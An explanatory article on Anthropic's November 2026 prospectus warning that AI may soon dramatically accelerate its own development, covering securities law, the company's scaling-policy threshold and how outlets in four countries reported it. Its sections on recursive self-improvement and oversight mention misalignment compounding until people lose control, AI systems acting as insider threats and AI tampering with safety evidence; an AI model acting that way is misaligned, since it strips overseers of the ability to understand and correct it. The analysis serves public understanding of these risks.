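# How the world's press reported Anthropic's November 2026 warning that AI may soon speed up its own development

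## The share offering and why a prospectus lists dangers

On 2 November 2026 the American AI company Anthropic amended the prospectus for its first public sale of shares to say that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of AI dramatically accelerating AI progress. This was news because a company about to raise tens of billions of dollars was telling investors, in a document they can sue over, that its products might soon speed up the development of their successors, which it had earlier linked to a loss of human control.

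Anthropic makes Claude, a family of AI models. People use Claude as a chatbot, and programmers use it as an agent, which works through a long task by itself, writing and running code as it goes. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president, founded the company with five others. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company on its cover pages as a public benefit corporation. Such a company must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of the people its conduct affects, and a stated purpose. Anthropic's purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Outside buyers get little say in how the company balances these, because the founders keep 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to stockholders and an independent trust chooses a majority of the board.

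### From confidential draft to Nasdaq

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Most of an S-1 is the prospectus, which investors are supposed to read before they buy. The SEC's staff review the filing and send questions, and the company routinely files amendments in response. The sale can go ahead only once the SEC declares the statement effective. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November, still left the price blank. Its cover carries the standard notice that the SEC has neither approved the shares nor vouched for the accuracy of the prospectus.

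The process had begun five months earlier, on 1 June, when Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1, which lets the SEC review a filing before the public sees it. On 28 September, the news agency Reuters reported on a copy of the draft it had seen. The Straits Times in Singapore ran the story as *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). An IPO, or initial public offering, is a company's first public sale of shares. Anthropic filed the S-1 publicly on 26 October and the first amendment a week later.

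On 10 November, eight days after using the word "imminently", Anthropic filed a second amendment saying it had now determined that it met the definition. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the three filings and quotes the company's reason. Anthropic based the determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Also on 10 November, Anthropic (2026) opened its roadshow, the round of presentations to large investors that comes before a sale, and gave an expected price of $70 to $78 a share.

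On 18 November Anthropic (2026) set the price at $83 a share and raised the number of shares on sale from 825 million to 980 million, with trading on the Nasdaq exchange to start the next day under the symbol "ANT". At that price, the company's own portion of the sale comes to about $79 billion before fees. An Associated Press story published by Scripps News, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026), put the company's value at $1.5 trillion. The warnings may have affected demand, but they did not keep the price from rising above the range that Anthropic had first proposed.

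### What a risk factor is

The warning of 2 November appears in the prospectus's risk factors, which describe what could make the investment lose value. Item 105 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rules on what companies must disclose besides their accounts, requires companies to discuss the "material factors" that make an investment "speculative or risky", as quoted in The National Law Review. Each risk needs its own heading and a concise explanation of how it affects the company or its shares. If the discussion runs past 15 pages, the company must add a summary of no more than two pages, according to the codified text at FindLaw.

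The test under Item 105 is whether a reasonable investor would consider a risk important. Companies do not have to estimate how likely the risk is. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that the significance of an event that may or may not happen depends on both its probability and its magnitude. A remote danger can therefore belong in a prospectus if it is large enough, and some of those Anthropic lists are extremely large.

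Liability also encourages companies to list dangers. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought the shares can sue if the registration statement misstated a material fact, or misled them by leaving one out. They do not have to show that the company meant to deceive anyone. Adding a danger takes only a paragraph, while leaving one out may lead to a lawsuit, so lawyers favor adding it. *Disclosing Risk Factors in Municipal Securities Offerings* (2023) is the National Association of Bond Lawyers' guidance on bonds that cities and states sell. It notes that issuers may choose to disclose facts that the law does not require "to help manage legal risks", so long as the addition does not itself mislead. Different rules govern company shares, but the incentive is much the same.

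When the SEC revised Item 105 in 2020, it said it wanted shorter lists of risks and fewer generic warnings, but it does not seem to have succeeded. Jay Ritter, a University of Florida professor who studies share offerings, said in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. The securities lawyers Gelfond, Wechsler and Cohen (2018) write in *Top 10 Practice Tips* that, in their experience, investors rarely make up their minds on the risk factors alone.

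Facebook's prospectus for its 2012 share sale shows how to read such a passage. Facebook warned that if it failed to keep its users or add new ones, its revenue and business might suffer significantly. It had about 900 million monthly users at the time and passed a billion before the end of the year. The warning was sound, because an advertising business depends on its audience. But Facebook was describing how its business could be harmed, without saying whether it would be. Reporting the warning as "Facebook expects to lose its users" would have misstated the company's view and turned out to be wrong.

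Not everything under the heading "Risk Factors" is hypothetical, though. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Alphabet, Google's parent company, over reports that presented security failures as only a possibility. The shareholders alleged that Alphabet already knew of one. A company that knows something has happened therefore risks being sued if it writes only that it "could" happen. "May" and "could" commit the company to very little, but a statement that something has already occurred, or that the company expects it soon, describes what the company itself knows, and a court can hold the company to it.

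Anthropic's list of risks is long for a prospectus. It fills about 90 of roughly 300 pages, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Reuters had earlier counted about 80 pages out of 261 in the main body of the draft, against about 38 out of 277 for SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. The comparison is only suggestive, because cautious lawyers and a hazardous business both produce long lists. The content sets Anthropic's list apart. Companies typically warn of competition, market demand and the struggle for talent, as the ABC News article points out. In September, before any draft had surfaced, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) called the end of civilization "a doozy of a risk factor" and expressed curiosity about how the lawyers would phrase it.

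### AI that builds AI

The hazard described in the November amendment is less dramatic. It is called recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems help to build their successors, which then help to build theirs. How serious the hazard is depends heavily on how much of the work the AI systems do.

In the mildest case, AI assists researchers. A person decides what to build and how, and asks a model for a piece of code along the way. Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* puts the company's use of early chatbots in this category, saying that between 2023 and 2025 staff had chatbots write short snippets of code and copied them into text editors.

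With more capable systems, AI does most of the research. Agents write the code, run the experiments and report what they find, while people choose the questions and decide which answers to trust. One researcher can then direct work that would once have taken a large team.

In the full form of the loop, AI designs its successor alone. People may still oversee the process, but the work no longer needs them, and its pace depends on computing power and how quickly the systems find better methods. Anthropic reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for this case, a system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and wrote in the essay that it had not reached that point and that nobody was certain to. Others use the term less strictly. Scientific American applies it to AI that improves itself with "little human input".

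The share of the work that people still do matters because of Amdahl's law, a rule in engineering. It holds that the parts of a job that do not get faster limit the speed of the whole. Suppose that three-quarters of the work of building a model is coding and running experiments, and that AI makes this portion ten times as fast. The whole job then goes only about three times as fast, because the remaining quarter takes as long as before. Even if AI did its portion instantly, the job could go at most four times as fast. Anthropic has seen this effect in practice, as people cannot review code as quickly as Claude produces it. Removing people from the work entirely would remove this limit, but it would also remove human checks. The essay warns that the rare cases of misalignment in today's models, meaning behavior at odds with what their makers intended, could compound as models build their successors,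 until people lose control of them.

The warning of 2 November was about speed, which is a separate question from autonomy. AI can make research much faster while people still run it.

Anthropic presents the loop to investors as both its strategy and a danger. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the October filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that "closing the loop" is the company's core business plan, and that Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds.

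Anthropic manages such dangers through its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which it first published in 2023. The policy is meant to decide in advance which abilities in a model would call for stronger safeguards, to check for those abilities as models improve, and to have the safeguards ready when they appear. The company also promises to publish risk reports, subject to outside review. Reaching one of the policy's thresholds therefore means that precautions are needed, and it can happen before anything has gone wrong. Zinner notes that the policy separates Anthropic's own plans from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, of which the company writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

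### The June essay

Anthropic published *When AI builds itself* on 4 June, three days after it submitted the confidential draft. The idea was therefore already public by November, but this time investors were reading it in a registration statement. Section 11 covers registration statements but not essays on a website.

Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, who wrote the essay, report that as of May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before the company released its coding agent Claude Code in February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Favaro and Clark call the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. When Anthropic polled 130 of its research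 staff in March, the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with the model Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Favaro and Clark suspect that this is somewhat high too.

Anthropic tested Claude on research as well as coding. In one experiment, Claude agents worked on the open AI safety problem of how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, at a cost of about $18,000. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

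The essay's evidence is weakest on whether AI can choose what to do next in research. Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had gone off on an unhelpful detour, and asked models what they would have done instead. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the human's 64% of the time. But the company had picked these moments because the human had chosen badly. On 127 others, where the researcher's next move was already strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time. Favaro and Clark concede that this kind of judgment still separates Claude from a system that could design its own successor. They still think progress is unlikely to stall, and expect AI to take over much of the development work while people continue to set its direction.

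Anthropic asked for "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", so that safety research and society's institutions could catch up. The word "option" matters because a worthwhile pause, on its account, would require several leading developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped, and training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. A company that stopped alone would mostly change who was in the lead. Anthropic expected that it would slow down or pause if its competitors verifiably did so. Fortune (2026) reported the essay the next day alongside the company's preparations to go public, and said Anthropic was "urging an industrywide pause".

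## What the 2 November amendment says

Most of the amendment concerns Anthropic's finances. A first amendment to an S-1 usually either answers comments from the SEC's staff or updates the accounts. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that this one updated the accounts. The October version covered the period to the end of June, and the amendment extended it to the end of September. The new accounts showed quarterly revenue of about $17 billion and an operating loss, after a profit the quarter before. Anthropic put the sentences about AI speeding up AI research among the risk factors, where a reader looking for the quarter's results could easily have missed them.

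### The new wording

In the main sentence, which Rijo quotes, Anthropic wrote that its internal estimates and its expectations for future models "indicate that we may imminently meet" its policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI".

"Imminently" is a strong word for a prospectus, though Anthropic qualified it with "may". The company was telling investors that the event could be very close, without saying that it would happen or giving a date. The evidence it cited was partly a forecast about models it had not yet released. The definition it might meet is in a voluntary policy that Anthropic wrote and can revise.

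Anthropic also wrote in the amendment that it had not designated any current model as over the threshold. That is compatible with the warning, because the pace of progress across several models can meet the definition even if no single model does. "Designated" also describes a decision by the company, not a measurement. A week later, Anthropic published the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which describes the model and its safety tests. Zinner reports that Anthropic did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". When Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met the threshold, it dropped the line about current models.

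A smaller change is in some ways more informative, because it reports something that had already happened rather than a forecast. In October, Anthropic had warned that it "may not identify a significant acceleration" in its development "until after it has occurred". On 2 November it added that it had "in the past not identified" one until afterward.

The acceleration in the prospectus that the company missed may be the faster progress of 2025, but this is only an inference. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, discusses that speed-up. According to Zinner, the company was fairly confident in the report that factors other than AI had caused it, but believed its models had been important in keeping the faster trends going.

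### When a risk has already happened

American courts have given companies a reason to make this kind of change. The most relevant rulings come from the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, where Anthropic is based.

The 2021 ruling *In re Alphabet* concerned Google+, Google's former social network. Shareholders alleged that Google discovered in early 2018 that a software fault had exposed users' private data for about three years. They also alleged that an internal memo warned executives of the trouble disclosure would bring. Alphabet then told investors in two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. The court held that these statements could mislead a reasonable investor.

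The same court went further in *In re Facebook* (2023). Facebook had warned in its annual report for 2016 that improper access to users' data could harm its reputation and business. Shareholders alleged that it had known for more than a year that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused such data. Facebook replied that its business had not yet suffered, so the harm it had warned of was still hypothetical. A majority of the judges held that the misuse had already happened, and that presenting it as only a possibility could mislead investors even if nobody yet knew how it would affect the business. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal, then dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding the case, which left the ruling in place.

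Both courts were deciding only whether the lawsuits could go ahead, and neither found that the company had deceived anyone. Both cases also involved periodic reports and a law that requires shareholders to prove intent or recklessness. Section 11 does not require proof of either, so a company has even more reason to be careful in a prospectus.

Anthropic's October wording had the form that the court criticized. If the company already knew that it had once noticed an acceleration too late, "may not identify" alone would have left that out, and the added words correct the omission. That may be why Anthropic made the change, but it is not established. The timing suggests another possible reason. On 5 November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an outside study of the same question, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic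 had the right to remove confidential information from the study before publication. It may have wanted its prospectus to be at least as frank as a study it knew was coming.

### How Anthropic defines the threshold

The definition in force on 2 November is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. The threshold covers AI that can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, first-rate research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics and weapons. For now Anthropic assesses only AI research, because it expects models to be relatively strong there and finds the field easier to measure. It also thinks faster AI research could very quickly bring on all the other dangers in the policy.

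Anthropic can meet the threshold in two ways. The first is to have models that could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it takes to mean within a factor of five. Mythos 5.2 does not seem close to this, according to its system card. The 2 November warning concerned the second way, which the policy calls "dramatic acceleration".

For that, Anthropic must "observe or expect" that AI capabilities as a whole are improving at twice the baseline rate. It must compare that pace with two baselines: the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automating research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity.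 Finally, the trend must look likely to accelerate progress further if it continues.

Doubling the fastest pace on record is a demanding condition, but others are lenient. The link to automation only has to be "plausible", and a doubling that the company expects but has not yet seen also counts.

Anthropic counts the rate of progress as doubled when one year brings as much progress as two years at the baseline pace. In the policy's example, developers in a normal year train with three times as much computing power as the year before, and better methods make each unit of computing power three times as effective. Together, these gains increase effective computing power ninefold. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for an increase of 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

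In this example, if computing power still only triples that year, better methods have to supply the remaining factor of 27 (81 divided by 3). They normally supply a factor of 3 a year, so 27 equals three normal years of improvements. To double overall progress without buying computers any faster, researchers would have to improve their methods three times as fast as before.

One news report described the threshold as two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, in one year. The doubling is right, but the baselines in the July definition depend on whether AI was contributing significantly to research, not on specific dates. The dates may come from an older version of the policy, since Anthropic lists an "updated threshold for automation of AI R&D" among the changes described in the August report.

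The difference could make the threshold harder to meet than the news report implied. If factors other than AI caused the 2025 speed-up, as Anthropic believes, and it lasted long enough, that faster year could count toward the baseline. Anthropic would then have to double a higher rate than the 2018 to 2024 average.

### Why the evidence arrives late

According to the prospectus, much of the evidence for acceleration "is derived from lagging indicators". The most direct evidence is how well finished models do on tests, and a finished model reflects research that its developer did months earlier. If Anthropic's researchers began working twice as fast in January, the first model to benefit might come out in the summer. One strong model could be a fluke, so it might take two or three more releases to establish a new trend. By then, the researchers would have been working at the new speed for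 a year or longer.

A measure from Anthropic's June essay illustrates both the method and its limits. It tracks the length of the tasks that AI models can reliably complete by themselves, measured by how long they take people. As of March 2025 that length had been doubling every seven months. By June 2026 it was doubling about every four, according to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO*. That pace is about 1.75 times as fast, and twice the original pace would mean doubling every three and a half months. But this measures one kind of ability, while the policy refers to capabilities as a whole. It also doesn't identify the cause, because the trend would look the same whether AI agents, new hires or bigger data centers produced it.

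The delay seems to have mattered. In August, Anthropic reported that its leading indicators, the signs that should move before test results do, pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published three days after the amendment, found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. If so, Anthropic told investors in November that a change might be imminent when it had already happened that summer.

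Allowing expectations to count is a sensible answer to this problem, because a company that waits for proof will take precautions too late. But outsiders find it much harder to check a forecast than a test result. Zinner points out that Anthropic had METR leave its forecasts for future models out of the published assessment, and that the company does not identify the models in the prospectus or say how much acceleration it expects from them.

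### How much Claude speeds up the research

In the prospectus, Anthropic says that Claude writes over 90% of the company's code, that each engineer produces 45 times as much code as in 2024, and that internal use of Claude has grown 250-fold. Fortune reported that in June the first two figures were more than 80% and about eight times.

The share of code fits the earlier figure well. The output per engineer is harder to reconcile, since it would have had to rise more than fivefold in about half a year. Engineers may have handed far more work to agents over those months, or the company may have changed how it counts. Anthropic's June warning about counting lines of code applies even more to a figure of 45. The 250-fold growth is even weaker evidence, because it measures how much the staff use Claude and would rise just as fast if ten agents attempted a task that one could have done.

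Even if every extra line of code is useful, these figures do not show that research has doubled in speed, because the slow parts of a job limit how fast the whole job can go (Amdahl's law). The following calculation is only an illustration, and its 40% figure is an assumption, not a number from Anthropic.

Suppose that coding takes up 40% of research time and becomes 45 times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before. The work that used to take one unit of time now takes 0.6 for the other tasks and 0.4/45, or about 0.009, for the coding. Research as a whole therefore becomes

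1 / (0.6 + 0.4/45) ≈ 1.64 times as fast.

The speed of research depends much more on the share of time that coding takes up than on the exact speedup in coding. If coding were only eight times as fast, as in the June essay, research would be about 1.54 times as fast, and if coding took no time at all, research would be 1.67 times as fast. Going from eight to 45 therefore adds very little. At 45 times the speed, coding would have to account for just over 51% of research time for faster coding alone to double the speed of research.

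However, the calculation does not show that Anthropic is below its threshold. AI also helps researchers read papers, plan experiments and interpret results. In the same example, if the other 60% of the work became 22% faster, research as a whole would go twice as fast. A modest improvement in the work that is still slow could speed up research more than another huge increase in code. Anthropic has not published the data needed to fill in these numbers.

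In the policy, Anthropic distinguishes its measure from "doubling researchers' productivity" because twice the input does not necessarily produce twice the progress. Researchers who design experiments twice as fast may wait longer for computers to run them, and the easiest improvements may run out sooner.

Additional computing power also makes it harder to tell why models improve. Rijo reports that by the date of the amendment Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, almost all for computing and infrastructure. Its commitment to Google's cloud service alone had grown from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week since the first filing. If its models improve much faster while this equipment comes into use, Anthropic will have to judge how much of the gain came from AI researchers and how much from the additional chips.

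### What happens once Anthropic meets it

Under the policy, Anthropic plans to strengthen its security and its oversight of its own work, but meeting the threshold does not oblige it to stop. For security, it plans ambitious research into protecting its systems from the world's best-equipped attackers. For oversight, it aims for what it calls an "eyes on everything" state. It would keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats, worrying behavior by insiders (including AI systems), and training that departs from its published account of how its models should behave.

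Anthropic also plans to assess Claude's behavior regularly, partly by examining the model's internal workings. It wants its own staff to become better at finding jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards, than all the outsiders in its bounty programs. The company reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it had finished a related but narrower goal on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with the results of several months of bounties. That goal covered only the filters that guard against chemical and biological weapons.

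Anthropic calls the goals in its safety roadmap "not hard commitments but rather public goals" and will openly grade itself against them. It makes a firmer promise to publish reports on these measures and have at least one disinterested outside expert review them. In a full review, the expert sees the report with almost nothing removed, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. The reviewing organization must not have a financial interest in the company.

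A full review is required when a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out so much that outside researchers could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the automated-research threshold, so the statement that Anthropic has not designated any current model has some practical effect. Read literally, the rule depends on a finding about a particular model, but Anthropic can meet the threshold on its overall pace without making one. The separate promise of outside review at the threshold may cover this case, but the policy would be clearer if both provisions used the same trigger.

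The policy's recommendations for the whole industry are much stricter, but Anthropic has not committed to following them alone. At this threshold, a developer should be able to argue convincingly that even attackers backed by leading states could not steal its models or use them to cause a catastrophe, and that its own chief executive could not misuse them. It should also show that the models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by themselves, taking into account that AI systems may have tampered with the evidence.

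Anthropic does promise to delay development as needed, but only if it has developed, or "will imminently develop", a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. The amendment brought the company closer to meeting the first condition. The second is much harder to meet, because a company with close rivals will rarely have clear evidence that they are far behind. Anthropic adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. But Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, and nothing in the policy's treatment of this threshold contradicts that.

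### Keeping people in control

Anthropic also said in the amendment that it was considering changes to its policies to keep humans in control. It did not commit to a particular change, and on 10 November it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold. Anthropic warns that as Claude does more of the work, the company may lose sight of some of its own processes, and people may struggle to understand or control them. In response, it plans to have AI examine the records of AI development, though people will then have to trust that AI.

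The most contested passage is about letting Claude build frontier models, the most advanced ones, without meaningful human supervision. News reports differ on whether Anthropic was prohibiting this, stating an intention or describing what it expected. The company could violate a prohibition or change an intention, while an expectation could turn out to be wrong.

The policy gives little support to the first reading. None of the measures that Anthropic plans for the threshold would bar Claude from working alone. The policy also requires Anthropic to include in its risk reports any internal model that it is using for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". This requirement would hardly be necessary if Anthropic had ruled out such research. The safest reading is that the passage describes what Anthropic currently intends or expects.

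For investors, those two readings differ little. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement is not an untrue statement of fact just because it proves wrong, although it can mislead if the company omits facts that undercut it. Shareholders might therefore have a case if Anthropic was already planning to let Claude work unsupervised when it filed the amendment, but probably not if it changed its mind a year later. Even a firm ban would not settle how much supervision counts as "meaningful", a word the technology commentator Shelly Palmer objects to.

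## How outlets in four countries reported the amendment

In the first hours after Anthropic filed the amendment, news agencies and business editors treated it mainly as quarterly results. The warning about faster AI research took longer to reach readers, and appeared mostly on technology sites and in articles by writers who had read the risk factors themselves. The reports compared below come from the United States, Singapore, France and China. Searches in Russian found no readable report of the amendment from that week.

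Four details show how close a report came to what Anthropic wrote. The first is the word "may", which makes the warning a forecast. The second is that the threshold is Anthropic's own. The third is that Anthropic had not designated any current model as over that threshold. Without this detail, readers could easily conclude that the Claude they use at work had become dangerous. The fourth is human supervision, because a report that omits it describes the speed of the research but not who would be in charge of it.

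### Reports that led with the accounts

The Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, had published *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (Associated Press, 2026) by 12:06 p.m. New York time on 2 November. The story's seven short paragraphs cover the quarter's revenue, a net loss of $23.3 billion and the company's spending commitments, of which $70 billion fell due within a year. They do not mention the threshold or any other danger from AI.

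Fortune, an American business magazine, ran its own story the same day. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) led with slower growth and the return to an operating loss. The magazine's summary of the article covers only the company's finances.

Singapore's main English-language daily, The Straits Times, ran a more cheerful story about the same numbers. *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026) appeared in its business section early on 3 November, local time. The paper did not write the story, which has a Washington dateline and a copyright label marking it as coming from outside the paper's publisher, SPH. The story opens with the surge in revenue and the nearly $900 billion in spending commitments, then reports that investors were growing nervous about the sums going into AI. The opening mentions safety only as the company's founding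 focus.

The three headlines are compatible, though they might seem to describe different companies. Revenue of $16.96 billion was about 12 times the $1.38 billion of a year earlier, a rise of more than 1,100%. It was 47% more than the $11.56 billion of the previous quarter, when revenue had grown by 144%. The Straits Times' headline compares the quarter with the same quarter a year earlier, and Fortune's compares the latest quarterly growth rate with the previous one.

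The losses differ for another reason. Fortune reported the operating loss of $567 million, which comes from running the business, while AP reported the net loss, which also includes items such as changes in the value of financing agreements. Over the first nine months of the year, one such accounting adjustment made up $94 billion of a $104 billion net loss.

Editors had good reason to lead with these figures. The accounts made up most of the new material, the October filing had left the total for spending commitments blank, and many investors wanted to know whether the company could pay for its computers. A seven-paragraph story about a document of several hundred pages has to leave out nearly everything, but AP's readers could not tell from this one that the filing contained a new warning.

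Two other writers led with the accounts but still reported the warning. Rijo founded PPC Land, a reader-funded site, in 2016 and writes it himself. It publishes in English, but nothing identifies it as American. His headline is about the operating loss, and the summary beneath it lists "new AI safety text" last, after revenue, the loss and the computing commitments. But the second paragraph quotes Anthropic's sentence, including the words "may imminently meet", and the article links to the filing. The site gives a reading time of 51 minutes, so the early placement probably mattered.

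In a summary for readers who know nothing about finance, Rijo also writes that Anthropic's AI may soon speed up its research "enough to trigger extra safety rules". This is clear and nearly right, but "rules" slightly overstates the plan, because most of what Anthropic plans to do at the threshold is a set of goals that it does not treat as hard commitments.

In China, the business news outlet Yicai published its own report on the morning of 3 November. 吕 (2026), in *Anthropic更新招股书* ("Anthropic updates its prospectus"), mentioned increased computing, the swing from profit to loss and a falling valuation in the headline. The article took the valuation from market information rather than the filing, reporting that some current and potential investors were considering a value of about $1.5 trillion for Anthropic, down from earlier expectations of about $2 trillion.

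The warning appears in 吕's third paragraph. A later paragraph places it on page 29 of the filing, keeps the word "may", names the policy, and adds that Anthropic had not found any current model to be over the threshold and was still assessing the data. Yicai also tried to explain the threshold, but used the 2018 to 2024 baseline, which does not match the July policy.

Yicai treated the acceleration partly as a question about the share price. It ended its article by saying that investors had shifted from pursuing revenue growth to asking whether profits would last, whether companies could honor their computing commitments, and whether AI really makes research more efficient. It warned that safety work and testing may fall behind the technology, but it left out human supervision, including Anthropic's statement that it was considering policy changes to keep people in control.

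### Reports that led with the warning

The French technology site Clubic published *Le créateur de Claude lance une mise en garde troublante sur l'IA* ("Claude's creator issues a troubling warning about AI") (Guyot, 2026) just before noon in Paris on 3 November. The whole article is about the warning, though the full headline also mentions the coming stock market debut. According to the summary beneath the headline, AI could ("pourrait") speed up its own development by helping researchers build new models, and this loop may advance faster than the methods people use to control it.

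Clubic's summary is careful, and its "could" fairly matches Anthropic's "may", though "troubling" is the site's own word. Anthropic had already made both points in its June essay. The summary omits what Anthropic added on 2 November, that the acceleration might be imminent by a measure the company had set for itself. A caption attached to the article includes the question of where the "critical threshold" lies but doesn't mention that Anthropic defined it.

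DoNews, a Chinese technology news site, published the fullest short account of the warning. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* ("Anthropic: may soon reach the threshold at which AI significantly accelerates R&D"), kept "may" in the headline. 杨 covers the third-quarter accounts in half a sentence, then explains that Anthropic based the warning on internal estimates and expectations for future models, names the policy, and says that the company had not found any current model over the threshold.

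杨 also covers human supervision, but the sentence is ambiguous. It says that Anthropic has "no plan" (没有计划) to let Claude design and build later frontier models entirely by itself, without real human supervision and understanding, even if this becomes technically possible. The sentence also includes the word "safely" (安全地), which is odd in a statement of what a company does not intend to do. The Chinese for "no plan" can also mean that nobody has worked out how to do it. On that reading, Anthropic was admitting that it lacked a safe method, which is much less reassuring than a decision not to try. The page's short description goes further than either reading and says Anthropic stressed that human supervision is indispensable.

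Both Chinese reports are also slightly milder than the English. They translate "imminently", the strongest word in the sentence, as "soon" (很快), and "dramatically" as a word closer to "markedly" or "significantly" (显著). Neither choice is a mistake, and Rijo also used "soon" to put it in plain English.

Xinzhiyuan, a Chinese outlet that covers AI, made the opposite mistake on the same day. It claimed in its headline that AI had already crossed the red line, but wrote in the article that the threshold was near. Only readers who went past the headline, rather than just seeing it shared online, could catch the mistake.

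The words "red line" are also misleading, because they suggest a limit that nobody is supposed to cross. Anthropic's threshold triggers extra precautions, and the company was expecting to reach it.

Xinzhiyuan's headline misreported the filing, though it may have been closer to the state of Anthropic's research than the filing was. Two days after the headline appeared, METR published its finding that it was plausible the company's models had crossed the threshold by mid-July. Within eight days of the headline, Anthropic announced that it met the threshold. Even that determination, dated 10 November, rested on expected future models, so it would not have supported a claim that today's AI had crossed any threshold.

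### The four tests

The table shows how each report did on the four tests. It covers the headline and summary for Fortune and Clubic, and the headline and opening for The Straits Times and PPC Land, which is as far as many readers get. A dash means the warning does not appear in that part.

| Report | Outlet | Led with | Keeps "may" | Names Anthropic's threshold | Says no current model is designated | Mentions human supervision |
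|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Associated Press | US news agency | Revenue and net loss | – | – | – | – |
| Nolan | Fortune, US business magazine | Slower growth, operating loss | – | – | – | – |
| The Straits Times | Singapore daily, outside copy | Rise in revenue | – | – | – | – |
| Rijo | PPC Land, independent site, country not stated | Operating loss | Yes | Yes | Not in opening | Not in opening |
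| 吕 | Yicai, Chinese business news | Computing costs, loss, valuation | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Guyot | Clubic, French technology site | The warning | Yes ("could") | No | No | Only as "control" |
| 杨 | DoNews, Chinese technology site | The threshold | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Every report in the table that carried the warning kept some form of "may". Only Xinzhiyuan exaggerated the warning, and only in its headline, which is the kind people readily share without the article. More often, reports left the warning out or described it too generally to convey the company's own standard.

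### What the news agencies spread

Many outlets reprint news agencies' stories, known as wire reports, often under their own headlines. If the agency leaves something out, so does every outlet that reprints the story unchanged. For instance, the web portal Netscape ran AP's report of 2 November in full, so its readers learned as little about the threshold as AP's other readers did.

AP did report the acceleration three days later, but its source was METR's study of 5 November. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) opened with the study's finding that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year before. Chan and Huamani explained that an outside study was news because most of what the public knows about the technology and its risks comes from the companies that make it.

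The article says Anthropic invited METR's researchers in, gave them internal data over about 11 weeks from mid-August to late October, and let them interview staff. Donations fund METR, and it takes no payment for such assessments, although AI companies do give it free access to their models. On 12 September, while the assessment was under way, Amodei publicly called for the industry to slow down.

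Readers could easily confuse the "twice as fast" in this story with the doubling in Anthropic's threshold. METR's estimate, as Chan and Huamani report it, compares how quickly models are improving at "well specified tasks" this year with how quickly they improved last year. Anthropic's policy covers AI capabilities as a whole, and its baseline is the pace of progress without significant help from AI. If last year's pace was already above that baseline, doubling it would more than meet the threshold for the tasks METR looked at. The estimate would not show how fast the models were improving at vaguer work, such as deciding which experiment to run. METR's researchers believed AI itself was responsible for much of the speed-up, which bears on the policy's other criterion.

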